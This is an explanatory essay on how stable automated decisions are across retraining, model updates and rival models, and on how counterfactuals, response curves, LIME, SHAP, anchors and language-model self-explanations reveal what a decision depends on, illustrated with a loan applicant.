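A crude method, for example, predicts the same chance of repayment for everyone, equal to the average in the lender's records. Deleting one of m records changes that average by at most 1/m, so β is 1/m if the loss is the size of the error. With 10,000 records, the error on new cases exceeds the training error by at most 0.06, with 95% confidence. With 100 records, the limit is 0.63, which is too loose to be of much use.

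The theorem concerns average error on new cases from the same source as the training data, so it guarantees very little about our applicant's decision. Retraining usually replaces many records at once, and swapping 1,000 of the 10,000 could move the average by as much as 0.1. Even a tiny change in a score can flip a decision at the boundary.

Some very simple methods lack uniform stability. Suppose the lender picks whichever of two fixed rules made fewer mistakes on past loans. If the counts are close enough, deleting one borrower from the data can make the lender switch rules, which changes every decision on which the rules differ. The average error barely changes, because the two rules made almost the same number of mistakes.

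### Equally accurate models that disagree

Our lender's formula could easily have a rival of this kind. Suppose a second formula gives income a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.05 and years in the job a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1. It also gives our applicant a score of −0.1 and refuses the loan. But the lender's formula approves an applicant on (50, 25, 1) and refuses one on (30, 25, 8), while the second formula does the opposite. If both predict repayment equally well, the lender can't choose between them on accuracy.

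*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the existence of competing models that perform almost equally well on a prediction problem but conflict about individuals. The models' accuracy limits how often they can conflict. When there are only two possible answers, two models disagree about a case exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If each model is wrong about 10 of 100 applicants, they can disagree about anywhere from 0 applicants, if they are wrong about the same people, to 20, if their mistakes don't overlap.

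Marx and colleagues measured how much models of similar accuracy can conflict on real data, using eight datasets from US studies of reoffending and missed court dates. The best known holds 5,380 records from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. An optimisation program found the most accurate scoring formula, which misclassified 32.7% of the records. Then, for each person, the program searched for the most accurate formula that would reverse that person's prediction. For 44% of people, it found one whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best. A single formula within that limit could reverse 17% of predictions.

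Across the eight datasets, the share of people whose prediction depended on the choice of formula ranged from 4% to 53%. In one dataset, it was 72.9% for African Americans and 37.2% for white people. These formulas were weak predictors, so they can disagree about many people, and the researchers deliberately searched for the worst case. When they fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions to the COMPAS data, they found conflicts for only 10% of people. A lender that tries a few alternative models will therefore find only the minimum share of people whose prediction depends on the choice of model.

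A newer study, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), reached a more reassuring conclusion. Singh and Castillo used records of 17,542 releases to rebuild RisCanvi, the recidivism risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They produced 78 similarly accurate formulas and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Two formulas picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, even though their weights differed a lot. Most disagreements were about people near the decision boundary.

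But for about 30% of people, at least one of the 78 formulas gave a different result. The 91% figure is useful to an organisation that wants to know how many decisions would change if it swapped formulas. For someone who wants to know whether their own result depended on the choice of formula, the 30% figure is more relevant, and a wider search would probably raise that figure.

Counting flipped decisions can miss serious disagreements between models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) describes two models that give identical yes/no answers but put one person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%. A lender that charges riskier borrowers more interest would charge that person very different rates depending on which model it used. More accurate models seem to disagree less. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that medical models with greater capacity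 conflicted less about individual patients.

### New versions of language models

For language models, the closest evidence comes from comparing successive versions under the same prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared grades from 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models with those of human assessors. The models graded how well a passage answers a search query on a scale from 0 to 3.

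Under the simpler of two prompts, the worst update replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini. The share of grades that matched human grades fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the other. Yu and colleagues report that 28.0% of the old model's correct grades became wrong, but that would lower the share by only about 16 points. The figures fit if 28.0% is a share of all grades, which would mean the new model got almost half of the old model's correct grades wrong.

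The simple prompt worked less well with GPT-5 mini than with its predecessor, but GPT-5 mini was more accurate on both sets under the other prompt, which makes the model answer a list of questions about each passage first. That second prompt had a worse failure between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, when the share of matching grades fell from 47.9% to 15.2% on one set and from 55.3% to 19.3% on the other. An update that improves accuracy can also introduce new errors. Under the simple prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 on both sets but got 5.7% of grades wrong that the older version had got right. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, that figure was only 2.3%.

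Some of that 2.3% may be run-to-run variation. The researchers ran the Gemini Flash models three times to check for this, and overall accuracy barely changed, but individual answers can differ between runs even when overall accuracy is steady.

### When the provider makes the change

A lender that rents its model may have to replace it when the vendor withdraws it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company told developers on 18 November 2025 that it would remove chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, and recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest instead. In October 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would remove GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. A lender that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 at the first deadline would have to check its decisions again about 14 months later. Training a private version would not avoid this, because OpenAI withdraws fine-tuned models along with their base models.

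Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Its *Model deprecations* page advises customers to test newer models well before the retirement date, after which requests to the old model fail. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, Make warned users of its automation service that any workflow calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would stop working.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that providers may silently put a new version behind an old name, which is harder to notice than a failed request. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" with its responses to help developers track such changes. Names that end in "latest" are especially prone to this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used such a name to request the decision system Jev, and did not log which version it received in its main runs.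 A lender should request a dated version where one exists and log which version it receives.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

The lender needs a fixed set of loan files to run through every new version before switching to it. A random sample shows how many decisions will change overall, and extra borderline files show where problems are likely. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found that the old model's low confidence in a correct multiple-choice answer was a fairly good guide to whether an update would make it wrong, but a much poorer guide for computer code. A loan decision is closer to a multiple-choice question, so the multiple-choice result may apply to the lender, though the study tested small, open models.

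The lender should run each file several times on the old model while it still can, and save the results. Then it runs the same files on the new model with the same prompt, documents and tools, and sorts the decisions by whether each model was right. For 1,000 files, the result might be:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

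Accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%, but 100 of the 1,000 decisions have changed. Sixty are corrected errors and 40 are new ones, which engineers call negative flips. Sheng and Lu divide the negative flips by the old model's correct answers, which gives a negative flip rate of 40/900, or 4.4%. Dividing by all the files would give 4.0%, so a report should specify which denominator it uses. The gain in accuracy may also be due to chance. If each changed decision were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would still occur about 6% of the time.

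When the lender cannot know the right decision, as with refused applicants, experienced loan officers will have to judge the files without knowing which model made which decision.

Next the lender subtracts the run-to-run noise, using the same calculation as for reworded letters. If the old model approves our applicant with probability 0.4 and the new one with probability 0.6, single runs of the two models will disagree 52% of the time, but the update accounts for only 4 of those 52 percentage points.

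Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared versions this way, running each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times on each version. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 points from Llama 3 to 3.1, but the newer version did reliably better on 11.0% of questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% of questions better and 12.7% worse. Comparing one run of each Llama version at temperature zero missed 42% of the changes that Cacioli classed as reliable.

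The word "reliable" is too strong here. Cacioli used a single noise threshold for all questions, and for the Llama pair, a change from five correct runs in ten to seven passed it. If both versions answered a question correctly half the time, chance alone would produce a change at least that large in about half of all comparisons, so the counts are probably too high. But among the questions that passed the threshold, the median change was five runs in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen, so there is little doubt that both updates made the models worse at some questions.

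Finally, someone has to read the files whose decisions changed and look for patterns. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics but better in law, psychology and economics, whereas Qwen 3 did worse in law. A lender might find that most of its new errors involve self-employed applicants. The lender should repeat the comparison when it replaces the search tool or any other component, because, as *RAGFlip* (2026) points out, a search system that is better on average can still do worse on individual queries.

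### Ways to limit the changes

Keeping the same model version prevents an update from changing any decisions, but it also preserves every old error. A lender can keep its own formula or an open model indefinitely, but it can keep a rented model only until the provider withdraws it. Switching back after an update can also make decisions worse. In tests by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to 3.1 worsened 6.7% of grades, while moving back worsened 21.8%.

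Sheng and Lu tried keeping the old model alongside the new one and sending it the riskiest 10% of cases. This fixed some errors the new model had introduced but also undid some of its corrections. Only one of the three trials they discuss produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

A lender that trains its own model can add a training penalty for disagreeing with the old model, ideally only on cases the old model got right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a stricter form that caps the negative flip rate at a chosen level. Cacioli cites an adapter between model versions that cut negative flips by up to 40%. Another method blends the old and new weights. Halfway between our two formulas, the constant is −1.45 and our applicant scores −0.05, so the lender still refuses the application. If the new formula was right about this applicant,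 blending repeats the old formula's mistake.

Averaging several models reduces the changes caused by chance in training. If the constant varied between retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 independent retrainings would have a standard deviation of 0.02. Decisions for applicants very close to the boundary could still flip. Singh and Castillo object that averages are harder to explain than a single formula. Combining language models from different companies may help less, because of the shared mistakes that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found.

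The lender can also decline to automate the decisions on which good models conflict. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes calculating a conflict ratio for each person to find these cases. If −1.5 and −1.4 are both defensible constants, our applicant's file goes to a loan officer. Human review seems the best remedy when conflicts are rare, but if models conflict on 30% of files, as in the Catalan data, the lender will need many loan officers. The officers may also follow whichever score they see. A lender could test for this by copying the design of *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions that randomly showed reviewers the score from one of two equally accurate models.

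Singh and Castillo prefer to give people the benefit of the doubt by using the lowest risk score that any of the 78 formulas assigns. Compared with the average single formula from their first round of training, this wrongly flagged fewer of the people who did not reoffend (27.8% instead of 43.0%) but missed more of those who did (31.1% instead of 17.0%). However, adding a formula can lower the minimum but never raise it, so how lenient the rule is depends on how many formulas were trained. A lender that approved everyone whom any good model approved would have the same problem, and more of its borrowers would default.

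### Is an arbitrary choice between models unfair?

Suppose the lender's two formulas are equally accurate, simple and even-handed between groups, and it deploys the one that refuses the applicant on (50, 25, 1). The applicant can point out that the other formula is just as good and would have approved the loan. The lender can defend using a model of this quality, but it has no reason for choosing the formula that refuses this person over the other one. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation.

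The argument assumes that people are owed a reason for a serious decision, not just a low average error rate. It won't persuade someone who cares only about the number of mistakes, since both formulas make equally many. The complaint is stronger if many lenders use the same model, or models with the same errors, because an applicant who loses out through one arbitrary choice may then lose out with all of them.

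Defenders of updating reply that a model cannot improve without changing some decisions. Raising accuracy from 90% to 92% does require changing at least 2% of decisions, and the people whom the old model wrongly refused have a strong claim to a better one. But in the table above, 10% of decisions changed, including 40 that went from right to wrong. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that changes without gains in accuracy can needlessly disrupt whatever depends on the old model. The lender could say that it had no way to make the 60 corrections without the 40 new errors, but this is convincing only if it tried one of the remedies.

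Having many good models also lets developers choose among them for reasons other than accuracy. Singh and Castillo looked for formulas with smaller gaps in error rates between groups, which gives a reason for the choice that an affected person could accept. But this standard may not narrow the choice to one formula. When Marx and colleagues used a similar standard to break ties on the COMPAS data, 102 formulas remained.

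Whether the lender can explain the changed decision to our applicant depends on why the constant moved. If the lender learned from another year of repayments that people with this score usually repay their loans, it can say that it corrected a mistake. If the software merely drew a different random sample from the same records, the lender has no such explanation for either the refusal or the approval.

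## Using explanations to show how a decision depends on its conditions

Suppose the lender tells our applicant that it refused the loan because the income was too low. As a claim about the system's behaviour, this means the system would have approved the loan if the income had been higher and everything else unchanged. The lender can check this by raising the income in the file and running the system again.

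*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) treats explanations of language models as claims about how an answer depends on its conditions. In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a computer program with a function that returns a random whole number. With the values 10 and 2, which the program calls "max" and "min", the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made an error in the range in 26 of 30 runs. An AI agent that investigates such errors for the researchers renamed the values "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, and Gemma then made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. So the explanation that Gemma relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic also held in cases other than the one it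 came from.

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, separate explanations that identify which inputs a system used from those that describe how it used them. Only the second kind can answer a question such as "How far would I need to move this attribute to change your decision?"

### Response curves

A response curve plots the score as one input varies and the others stay fixed. For our applicant, the income curve is a straight line that rises by 0.05 for every extra 1,000 and crosses zero at 42,000. The line for the debt ratio slopes down and crosses zero at 22.5%, and the line for years in the job crosses zero at five years. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, call these individual conditional expectation curves and draw one for every case in a dataset on the same chart.

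The slope shows how stable the score is. If it is gentle, small errors in the input barely change the score, while a sudden step means two nearly identical applicants get very different scores. Extending the curve to absurd values is also a quick check of robustness. The formula's income line never levels off, which is why an income typed in the wrong unit led to approval.

An older chart, the partial dependence plot, averages the individual curves. To find its height at an income of 50,000, the lender sets every applicant's income to 50,000, leaves their other details unchanged and averages the scores. Averaging can hide effects that run in opposite directions. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which one input raised the outcome steeply in half of the cases and lowered it just as steeply in the rest. On the averaged curve, the input appeared to have no meaningful effect, although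 the individual curves clearly rose or fell. A lender could likewise conclude that years in the job had no meaningful effect when long service raised the scores of employees and lowered those of the self-employed.

*Non-linear Phillips Curve for India* (2025), which uses these charts to analyse inflation, points out that the averaged curve also assumes the inputs are uncorrelated. If most high earners have been in their jobs for a long time, setting everyone's income to 200,000 creates applicants who earn that much but started work today. The average then includes the model's scores for applicants who are very rare in reality.

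Both kinds of curve usually vary one input at a time, so they miss the effects of combined changes. As the section on robustness showed, errors of 1,000 in income, one point in the debt ratio and half a year in the job can together get our applicant the loan. Each curve alone makes its error look harmless, because none of the three errors lifts the score above −0.05 by itself.

For a language model, the curve shows the probability of approval, and each point is estimated from repeated runs. With 20 runs per income, an estimate near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.11, so a small dip in the curve is very weak evidence of a real drop.

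### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a changed version of a case that would have received a different decision. Our applicant has three simple ones: an income of 42,000, a debt ratio of 22.5%, or five years in the job. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals to help people understand automated decisions, contest them and get a better result next time, without requiring lenders to reveal their models. The idea has some support in European law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, and that merely handing over the algorithm would not be concise or intelligible enough.

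Software finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change that flips the decision, so someone has to define "smallest". If it means the shortest straight-line distance, our applicant would need to change all three inputs, with an income of about 40,400, a debt ratio of about 24.7% and roughly eight and a half more months in the job. Most applicants would probably rather hear about a larger change to just one input.

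Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that flips the decision when changed, where no smaller subset would flip it. They remove the evidence an input provides, for example by substituting a typical value. Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 50,000, a debt ratio of 30% and six years in the job. Substituting the average income raises our applicant's score to 0.4, and substituting the average years raises it to 0.1, so either input explains the refusal. Substituting the average debt ratio lowers the score to −0.3. The debt ratio is therefore not part of the explanation, even though cutting it to 22.5% would win approval. The method identifies the inputs that counted against the applicant, which may differ from those the applicant could change to get approved.

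Counterfactuals are useful for testing stability because they show how close the decision boundary is and which changes in the inputs would cross it. If a different greeting in the covering letter is enough to get the loan, the decision depends on something it shouldn't. But a counterfactual describes only one point on the other side of the boundary. The formula approves every income above 42,000 if the other facts stay the same, whereas a more complicated model might approve at 42,000 and refuse at 45,000.

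Counterfactuals can also go out of date. If retraining changes the formula's constant from −1.5 to −1.6, an applicant who has raised their income to 42,000 will now need 44,000 for approval.

### Sufficient conditions

A sufficient condition is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are. Under the loan formula, an income of at least 60,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30% guarantee approval regardless of years in the job, because the lowest possible score is then 3.0 − 1.2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.3. A sufficient condition for our applicant's refusal needs all three inputs: an income of at most 40,000, a debt ratio of at least 25% and at most four years in the job.

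Those limits have some slack. The income limit could rise to just under 42,000, or the limit on years to just under five, but not both. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) gives a general method for widening limits like these. It starts with a set of inputs whose exact values guarantee the decision, then widens each value into the largest range for which the guarantee still holds. An input drops out if its range grows to cover every possible value. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) uses an optimisation solver to calculate the limits one input at a time. The order can matter because the first input may use up the slack.

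Such a condition is a proof of robustness over a stated region, with the same limits as the proofs discussed earlier. It also doesn't cover decisions outside that region. For example, many people who earn less than 60,000 get loans, and the condition for approval doesn't explain why.

For models too complicated for proof, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced the anchor, a rule under which the decision nearly always stays the same. The software tests candidate rules on random variants of the case. A rule's precision is the share of variants satisfying it that get the same decision as the original, and its coverage measures how many cases it applies to. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision passes a chosen threshold with high confidence. In an example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the anchor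 for a positive prediction on restaurant reviews is the presence of four particular words, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

The exceptions to a rule may all be the same kind of case. Among applicants with an income of 50,000 and a debt ratio of 30%, the formula approves those who have been in their job for at least two years. If years in the job range evenly from 0 to 10, a rule that predicts approval from income and debt alone has a precision of 80%, and every exception is someone who has been in their job for less than two years.

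*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a more general result about decision trees, models that reach a decision through a series of yes/no questions. If the trees can have any depth, an anchor with less than perfect precision is completely uninformative, because a tree could behave in any way on a given sample and still have that anchor. A perfect anchor does guarantee the same decision throughout a region. The proof allows for very contorted trees, and an anchor with a precision of 0.97 is surely decent evidence about an ordinary model, but it doesn't guarantee what the model will decide for the next applicant.

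Anchors are least helpful for cases like our applicant's. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023) notes that near the decision boundary, anchors can become complicated or cover very few cases.

### Local approximations

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which imitates a complicated model in the neighbourhood of one case. The software makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies closer to the original count for more. A copy z of a case x gets the weight

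exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

where D is the distance between them and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

LIME would recover the formula's weights of 0.05, −0.04 and 0.1 from numerical copies of our applicant's file, because the formula is already a weighted sum. For text, LIME deletes words at random. With the language model, it would estimate which words in the covering letter raise or lower the probability of approval. A large weight on a word like "holiday" would be a reason to test that word properly.

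The fitted weights show how sensitive the score is close to the case, but they can miss effects that appear only further away. Suppose the lender also refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40%. If the copies only vary our applicant's ratio between 20% and 30%, the explanation will not reflect that rule. A larger neighbourhood would include it, but a weighted sum would then fit badly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the copies and showing the result to the user.

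LIME is also expensive to use with language models. In 2016 it could explain one prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. A lender would have to pay for 5,000 runs of a language model to explain a single refusal the same way, and variation between runs would add noise to the fit.

### Attributions

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides the gap between a case's score and the average score among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from the average score, adds the applicant's facts one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. Since the order can matter, it averages over every order:

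φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(M − |S| − 1)!/M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input i, M is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the expected score when only the facts in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out input i. Order matters, for example, when a model gives a point only to people with both a high income and low debt, and hardly anyone has either. For someone with both, whichever fact is added second raises the expected score by nearly the whole point, so on average each fact contributes about half a point.

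For a weighted sum with independent inputs, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. With the averages given earlier, income contributes 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5. The table also shows the contributions when the lender compares the applicant with the customers of one branch, whose averages are an income of 40,000, a debt ratio of 20% and five years in the job.

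| Compared with | Average score | Income | Debt ratio | Years in job | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.4 | −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| One branch | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Both rows cover the same applicant, formula and decision, but neither shows what change would reverse the decision. In the comparison with all applicants, the applicant's debt ratio counts in favour of the loan, yet reducing it further is one way to get approved. In the comparison with the branch, income contributes nothing, although another 2,000 would be enough for approval.

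Fernández-Loría and colleagues make a similar point about a refused applicant whose two most important inputs are income and loan amount. The applicant can't tell from the weights alone whether changing one of these inputs, or even both, would be enough to get the loan. An input can also contribute a lot to the score without affecting the decision. Someone with an income of 80,000, a debt ratio of 10% and 20 years in the job scores 4.1. The years in the job contribute 1.4 of that relative to the average, but the person would get the loan even with none.

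Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that attributions can mislead in this way for SHAP and any other method whose contributions add up to the gap between the model's prediction and its average prediction, and which treats inputs separately when the model does. For any two ways a model might respond to an input near a given case, such as rising or falling, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that responds each way, and both have exactly the same attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing which way the model responds. This happens because the attribution also depends on how the model treats cases far from the one in question.

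A worst-case theorem may reveal little about the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten neural networks on each of several real datasets. SHAP predicted whether raising an input would raise the output about as well as random guessing. LIME and the model's slope could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. Weighted sums like our formula are an exception, because anyone who knows the averages can recover an input's weight by dividing its contribution by the applicant's distance from the average. This doesn't work when that distance is zero, as it is for income at the branch.

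An attribution explains why this applicant scored below average and is a convenient way to choose inputs for further tests, but it is a poor way to detect that a model has changed. When retraining raised the formula's constant enough for our applicant to get the loan, all three contributions stayed the same and only the average score rose.

### Why one explanation of one run is not enough

An explanation of a single run does not show whether the decision is repeatable. If the language model refuses our applicant and cites the debt ratio, it might refuse the same file every time or only one time in ten.

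Running each file only once makes a counterfactual easy to misread, as it did with the comparisons of reworded letters. If the model approves with probability 0.4 regardless of income, it will still refuse the original and approve a copy with the income changed to 42,000 in 24% of such tests.

Karvonen and colleagues ran each version 30 times. They counted a change as mattering only if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as not mattering only if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. These thresholds are a sensible way to get clear test questions, but a lender should also care about effects between them. A lending system has a serious fault if an irrelevant detail lowers an applicant's chance of a loan by 30 points.

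Rerunning the model can also show whether the grounds for a decision are stable. If it refuses the same file ten times and changing the debt ratio reverses the result every time, the lender has learned that the refusal depends on that ratio. If the explanations cite debt for five refusals and the applicant's short time in the job for the other five, the stable decision may rest on unstable reasons. But the variation may instead come from the explanation method. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) note in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* that methods based on random sampling can give different explanations for identical inputs.

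The same comparison is useful when a lender replaces a model. The rival formula from the previous section also refuses our applicant, but approval would require an income of 42,500 instead of 42,000, or four and a half years in the job instead of five. A lender that compares only decisions could miss this difference until the two formulas give different decisions for another applicant.

### Reasons that language models write

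Language models can write explanations of their own decisions. If a model writes that it refused a loan because the applicant's debt ratio was too high, a reader would expect it to approve a similar applicant with much less debt, and to refuse the original applicant even if the tone of their letter changed.

Written explanations help people and programs predict how a model's decision would change under different conditions, but only to a degree. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how each model would answer for real cases that differed in one or two details. Seeing the explanation eliminated between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, depending on which model had written it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict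 Model Behavior?* (2026) had both people and models make predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

Some explanations strongly suggested the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Across the models, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

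Unreliable decisions also limit how useful any explanation can be. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly to measure how predictable they were. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have eliminated only 78% of the errors, because the model's answers varied. The actual reduction was 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had some other cause. A lender can best use a written reason as a suggestion about which fact to change in the next test.

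### What explanations add to testing

A lender that can change a file and rerun the model may seem not to need explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues lean toward this view and recommend running the model many times on changed cases once the question is clear. Karvonen and colleagues accept that predicting the result of a change is not useful in itself when anyone with access to the model can make the change and observe the result.

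There are too many possible changes to test them all. Our three inputs alone allow over a million different files, if income runs from 0 to 200,000 in steps of 1,000, the debt ratio from 0% to 100% in whole points and years in the job from 0 to 50. Running each file ten times would take more than ten million runs, and rewording the covering letter would add more. Explanations can suggest which changes to test. The agent in the Karvonen study forms a hypothesis about what caused a behaviour and tests it with 5 to 15 edits, costing about $1 to $2 per investigation. In one case a model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The cause was the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted", and the story stayed a comedy when the agent changed this to "I love being accepted". A standard set of paraphrases could easily have missed this cause.

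Looking inside the model has not made this search easier so far. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a language model's internal activity, and none improved predictions of which edits would change its behaviour. The tools' output usually contained references to both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other.

Explanations can also extend test results to untested cases. In *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for safety-critical systems, Ward lists predicting future behaviour as one reason to want them. A condition proven sufficient for a decision covers every file in its range. Other explanations provide only hypotheses about untested cases, as when the finding about "max" and "min" suggested trying "upper" and "lower". Sheh and Monteath warn that if an explanation comes from observing a system from outside, probing further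 is generally the only way to know where it fails.

Explanations are perhaps most valuable for exposing decisions that are stable, and even correct, for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell whether messages from old internet discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It classified 94% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

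This program would do well on many of the tests described so far. It gives the same message the same label every time, and reordering the words makes no difference because it looks only at which words appear. The messages held back for testing shared the same quirk, so accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. A tester who happened to remove the message headers might have found it, but the explanation gave a reason to remove them. Removing them only partly fixed the problem, because the program then relied on the names of people who posted often.

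Ribeiro and colleagues also cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model could use the numbers to make accurate predictions in testing and then fail on new patients. A loan model could go wrong similarly if one branch put a reference code on every letter and its customers happened to repay well.

Someone still has to recognise that the reason is bad. The word "Posting" is obviously irrelevant to religion, but it is less obvious whether a lender should consider an applicant's years in the job. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, point out that these methods can show which inputs influence a decision without showing that they should. The justification has to come from the people who chose the data and trained the model.

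### Which explanation answers which question

| Question about behaviour | What answers it | For our applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Does the same file get the same decision? | Repeated runs; a single explanation cannot | The language model approves 40% of the time |
| How does the score respond to one fact? | Individual response curve | The score rises by 0.05 per 1,000 of income |
| Does a fact affect everyone alike? | Individual curves for many applicants | Under the formula, the lines are parallel |
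| What change would flip the decision? | Counterfactual | Income of 42,000, debt ratio of 22.5% or five years in the job |
| Over what range is the decision fixed? | Proven sufficient condition | Refusal if income is at most 40,000, debt ratio at least 25% and years at most four |
| Which facts matter close to this case? | Local approximation (LIME) | Weights of 0.05, −0.04 and 0.1 |
| Why does the score differ from the average? | Attribution (SHAP) | Income −0.5, debt +0.2, years −0.2 |
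| Does a new model use the facts differently? | The same curves or counterfactuals for both models | The rival formula requires 42,500 instead of 42,000 |
| Is a steady decision based on a bad reason? | LIME, SHAP or a written reason to find a suspect, then repeated runs with it changed | Remove the suspect words from the letter and compare approval rates |

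## Checking that the explanations are themselves dependable

Suppose the lender runs LIME on our applicant's refusal, and it ranks income as the most important input. A colleague runs it again on the same file, and it ranks the debt ratio first. The decision has not changed, so the difference comes from LIME.

Explanations need some of the same tests as decisions. The lender can check whether an explanation method is steady, meaning that it gives the same answer when it explains the same decision twice and gives similar explanations for similar cases. The lender can also check whether different methods agree, and how faithful an explanation is, meaning how accurately it reports what the decision depended on. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that people often assume an explanation of one case also holds for similar-looking cases. They may then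 act on it wrongly, and an unfaithful explanation can mislead them even about the original case.

### Explaining the same decision twice

LIME's answers vary because it works from randomly altered copies of the case. The loan formula is fixed, so we can use it to show how much the answers can vary for this reason alone. Suppose LIME is given only the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. It makes 100 copies of our applicant's file, adding random amounts from a bell curve with standard deviations of 5,000 in income, 5 points in the debt ratio and 2 years in the job. It then fits a weighted sum to the 100 decisions (counting every copy equally, for simplicity) and ranks the inputs by how much a change of one standard deviation in each moves the result.

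With unlimited copies, those effects would be 0.26 for income and 0.20 for each of the other two, so income would come first. With 100 copies, each effect has a standard error of about 0.03, and another input comes first about 19% of the time. Two runs of LIME would therefore put different inputs first roughly a third of the time. With 1,000 copies, the standard error falls to 0.01 and income almost always comes first.

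Fixing the random seed would make the ranking repeatable, but only by keeping one arbitrary set of copies, just as a stored decision keeps one arbitrary run. Using more copies is better. SHAP avoids this problem with three inputs because software can work through all eight sets of known facts. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets, so software usually samples them, which makes the explanation subject to chance again.

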